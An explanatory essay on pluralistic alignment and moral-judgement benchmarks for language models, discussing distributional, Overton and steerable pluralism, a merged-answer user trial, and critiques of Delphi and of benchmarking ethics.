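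A verdict that a model draws at random to match the spread of human opinion has no convictions behind it, even if the model can write a plausible explanation for it. A friend's advice normally comes from convictions that the friend applies to other cases too, and the person asking can question them. Random verdicts still have some merit. People who ask only one friend also get advice that depends on luck, and a society in which friends give different advice preserves more views.

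The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because an assistant can preserve the range of views without siding with each one as often as people do. It could tell every user that most people would excuse the sister, that a sizable minority would blame her, and why. Unlike "you were wrong", this answer describes the disagreement without taking a side. Its accuracy depends on what people think, and a user can accept it and still disagree with the majority. A benchmark that forces the model to choose between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" can't give credit for such an answer.

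### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic. The first is named after the "Overton window", the political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time.

| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | Its answer to the airport story |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents all the reasonable answers | Explains why some people excuse the sister and others blame her |
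| Steerable | Answers faithfully from a perspective that someone has specified | Blames her if told to treat every promise as binding |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Excuses her in about 62 percent of replies and blames her in the rest |

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* states the distributional kind as a formula. (A survey of the field, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), is the source of the notation used here.) If x is the question, y an answer and g the chosen population, the model's probabilities P_M should approximate the human ones, P_H:

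P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g).

The benchmarks in this field test distributional pluralism. Russo and colleagues' main measure, which compares how often the model and the commenters give each verdict, fits the definition closely. Asking a model to state the percentages tests whether it can estimate the distribution, which it could do without being pluralistic in any of these ways. Personas and Dynamic Moral Profiling steer each answer towards a perspective, but researchers score the combined answers against the population. A good result doesn't show that any single answer was faithful to its persona or profile, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

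Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating populations, piloting surveys and studying culture. They discuss advice under Overton pluralism, and criticize models for often giving confident but inconsistent advice. Russo and colleagues cite their paper when judging moral advice by its distribution, but it offers only weak support for doing so. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that one model may be unable to satisfy both ideals. An assistant that explained both sides to everyone would not match the forum, where most commenters pick a side.

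Presenting every reasonable answer also has difficulties. Someone must again decide what is reasonable, and giving equal space to a common view and a rare one can create a false impression of balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, which would correct that impression. But Chen and colleagues' experiment showed that people who learn they are in the minority are especially likely to soften their judgment. To reduce this pressure, an assistant might do better to explain the reasons for each answer first and give the percentages only if the user wants them.

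A steerable model leaves more of the choice of perspective to the user, who might ask how a case looks to someone who puts family first. This works less well for people who don't know which perspective they want, and developers must still decide which perspectives to refuse. Broad labels such as "conservative" can also reduce a varied group to a stereotype.

### A trial of merged answers

Developers can produce Overton-style answers in several ways. The Modular Pluralism system combines a general model with models of particular communities and uses another model to summarise their comments. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to present several perspectives.

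Russo and colleagues tested a version of Dynamic Moral Profiling for users who see only one reply. This version merges several value profiles into one explanation meant to cover the range of reasonable views. They showed 100 people five dilemmas each, with an ordinary explanation and a merged one in random order. Participants rated both from 1 to 7 and chose the one they preferred. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference.

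| Measure | Ordinary | Merged | Reported p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects several reasonable perspectives | 4.11 | 4.46 | below 0.001 |
| Useful | 4.92 | 5.02 | 0.081 |
| Clear | 5.18 | 5.24 | 0.19 |
| Respectful | 5.31 | 5.34 | 0.42 |
| Safe | 5.44 | 5.47 | 0.38 |
| Preferred overall | 48.4% | 51.6% | 0.032 |

Participants noticed the wider range of perspectives, but the increase of 0.35 points was modest, and the merged answers scored only slightly above the middle of the scale. The ratings show no evidence that merging made the answers less clear or less useful.

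The evidence for the reported preference is much weaker than a p-value of 0.032 would normally indicate. One hundred people judging five pairs each make 500 comparisons, of which 51.6 percent is 258. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time, so p should be about 0.5 on a simple binomial test. Reaching the reported p-value with the same percentage would take roughly 4,500 comparisons. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people prefer or dislike merged answers.

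The participants were also judging other people's problems. Someone in the middle of a family quarrel might find an even-handed answer more helpful than the participants did, or more frustrating. Researchers could run a trial with people who have dilemmas of their own and ask them a few weeks later whether the answer had raised something they hadn't considered.

### Measuring the gap without trying to close it

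Taubenfeld and colleagues avoid the normative argument by calling their comparison of models and people a diagnostic and not a target. They explicitly do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population, and they leave open what it should ideally do when people are divided. Users value consistent answers, but a consistent answer pushes everyone the same way. The researchers think people need to know where this happens before deciding what to do about it.

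This is a sensible use of the measurements. If a model excuses the sister in all 20 answers, the gap between 100 and 62.5 percent gives researchers a reason to investigate. They might find that the answers tend to favor whoever is asking, or that they rely heavily on a detail many readers missed. The error would be the same size in both cases, even though favoring the asker would be a fault and relying on the detail might be a strength.

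The gap between human and model disagreement becomes a target, rather than only a diagnostic, once developers train or prompt a model to reduce it. This needs no moral defense if the model is meant to simulate the forum, because a simulation is supposed to resemble what it simulates. If the model is an assistant that gives advice, the developers would need to argue that uniform verdicts narrow people's views, and to answer the objection that varying the verdicts lets chance decide which one a user gets.

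### Matching verdicts and moral competence

Some critics think comparing verdicts, whether with a majority or with a distribution, misses most of what makes someone good at moral reasoning. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with some reference standard. Only 13 tested whether a model could be steered, and only three tested whether it could tell when it needed more information. The forum has a verdict for cases that need more information, INFO, but the Moral Dilemma Dataset drops it.

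They argue that, outside extreme cases, researchers can't obtain a correct moral answer to score against. Combining many people's judgments doesn't produce one either, because the result depends on the method and the combined views may contradict one another. Suppose three judges agree that the sister acted wrongly only if her promise still bound her and she had no adequate excuse.

| | Promise still binding? | No adequate excuse? | Was she wrong? |
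|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Even when each judge is consistent, a majority vote can accept two conditions and reject what follows from them. A benchmark that keeps the whole distribution can avoid this problem because it doesn't treat the majority verdict as correct, so it doesn't need to combine the judgments into one. The problem returns if an assistant has to act on the distribution, because verdicts drawn at random will be inconsistent too.

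Snoswell and colleagues propose judging a model by four standards for a reasonable agent instead of against a correct answer. A reasonable agent's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it can give adequate reasons for them, it treats morally similar cases alike, and its mistakes are reasonable. People can cooperate with such an agent because they can predict how it will respond to reasons. A model that always excused the sister could meet all four standards and still have an error of 0.375 on that story. A model that drew its verdicts at random from the human split would match that split on average, but it would often treat identical cases differently.

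Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, make a related objection with an analogy from mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, so predicting those answers would not make it good at mathematics. They name r/AmItheAsshole as a source of data that researchers use in this way.

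Their experiments suggest that the way researchers present a case also affects how well models do compared with people. For 12 published scenarios, 590 people compared answers from six models with answers from non-experts. No model did significantly worse than the non-experts on any of five aspects of moral reasoning, even though the researchers had picked the best human answer to each scenario. In a second experiment, they wrote new scenarios that buried the morally relevant facts among irrelevant details, and several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts. The models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. But presentation also matters in tests that use forum posts, since the poster has already chosen which facts to tell.

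A defender of descriptive benchmarks can accept nearly all of this. Predicting verdicts is a different skill from reasoning well, and it has its own uses. It helps a mathematics teacher to know which mistakes pupils will make, and a mediator to know how each side will see a quarrel. The analogy is also imperfect, because arithmetic has an answer key. Snoswell and colleagues, all three of whom also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, deny that most hard moral questions have one. People can still reason badly about such questions by misreading the facts or contradicting themselves, but a minority verdict alone doesn't show that they have. The objection succeeds against anyone who presents a close match with the forum as evidence of moral competence.

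### Learning ethics from a crowd

An earlier dispute concerned Delphi, a system from the Allen Institute for AI that answers moral questions in a few words. Its developers trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million judgments, mostly from educated white Americans. Delphi labels "killing a bear to save a child" as okay but killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

Delphi's developers described it as a model of descriptive ethics. Talat and colleagues reply that any system that issues moral judgments is also normative, because "it's wrong" tells people how they ought to behave, whatever the system's makers intended. They also object to treating an average of opinions as a moral standard. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be close to the truth because the ox has a definite weight that someone can measure. In their view, there is no similar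 measurement for checking a crowd's moral opinions.

Keeping the whole distribution partly answers this objection, because the minority's judgments no longer disappear into an average. But it doesn't protect a small group from a hostile majority, since each view still counts in proportion to the number of people who hold it. It also strengthens another objection from the same critics. We expect a description of a population to contain conflicting judgments, but a moral adviser that adopted all of them would contradict itself.

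Talat and colleagues raise two further concerns. The first is that a trained model preserves the opinions of one population at one time, and its users can't debate the people whose judgments it combines. The second is that it is unclear who is responsible for the model's verdicts, because no single annotator holds the resulting set of views and the model can't be held to account.

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) defends the descriptive approach and traces it to a procedure that Rawls proposed in 1951, in which a philosopher would collect many people's judgments of particular cases and look for the patterns behind them. Jiang and colleagues released the judgments without necessarily endorsing them, and they concede that a model trained on a crowd will pick up the crowd's prejudices. Rawls later held that ethical theory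 has to use general principles of justice to correct common judgments, and common judgments to correct the principles. Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi supplies only the part that starts from common judgments.

Whether this defense works depends on whether the system reports people's views or gives its own verdicts. A survey could check the statement "Most of our American participants would call this wrong," but Delphi gives answers like "It's wrong," which a survey can't check. Talat and colleagues allow that such data might help measure a population's ethical views, provided that researchers justify the method against surveys and other established techniques. A benchmark that asks what percentage of people hold each view fits this limited use more easily than one that asks for verdicts.

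The same finding can count for or against a system, depending on the system's purpose. *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?* (2022) gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that, with some inconsistencies, its answers reflected the moral principles associated with its annotators' demographic groups. The paper also questioned whether this is desirable. It is a success if Delphi is meant to describe those annotators, but a problem if it is meant to advise the general public.

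### Whether ethics can have a benchmark

*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. A benchmark needs correct answers, and moral questions have correct answers only if some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks, a view called moral realism. Some philosophers reject this view, holding either that moral claims express attitudes and can't be true or false, or that they are all false. Researchers who build an ethics benchmark therefore assume moral realism, which they would need to prove.

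LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The results record what people said they would accept. Using them to decide how cars ought to behave means deriving an "ought" from an "is", a fallacy philosophers have discussed since David Hume. LaCroix and Luccioni also criticise Lourie and colleagues for suggesting that their dataset of dilemmas could help models learn "basic ethical understanding".

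The argument about moral realism does not undermine a descriptive benchmark, because the benchmark needs only facts about people. Five of eight commenters excused the sister, whether or not there is a moral fact about what she did. Lourie and colleagues define their main task descriptively, as predicting whom a given community would consider to be in the wrong, but their remark about ethical understanding goes beyond description.

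LaCroix and Luccioni also argue, without relying on moral realism, that no dataset can cover every unusual situation, so a system may do well on a test and fail badly on a rare case with serious consequences. This applies to descriptive benchmarks too. A low average error on family quarrels and restaurant disputes is little evidence that a model can predict how people would judge a case unlike any on the forum. A poor forecast does less damage in a sociological study than in a machine that acts on it.

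They recommend that researchers speak of "values" instead of "ethics", because the word "values" leads people to ask whose values a system reflects. A benchmark that reports the full distribution of a named community's verdicts, with the dates of the posts, already comes close to following this advice. A company that used a good score on that benchmark to advertise its model as "more ethical" would not be following it.
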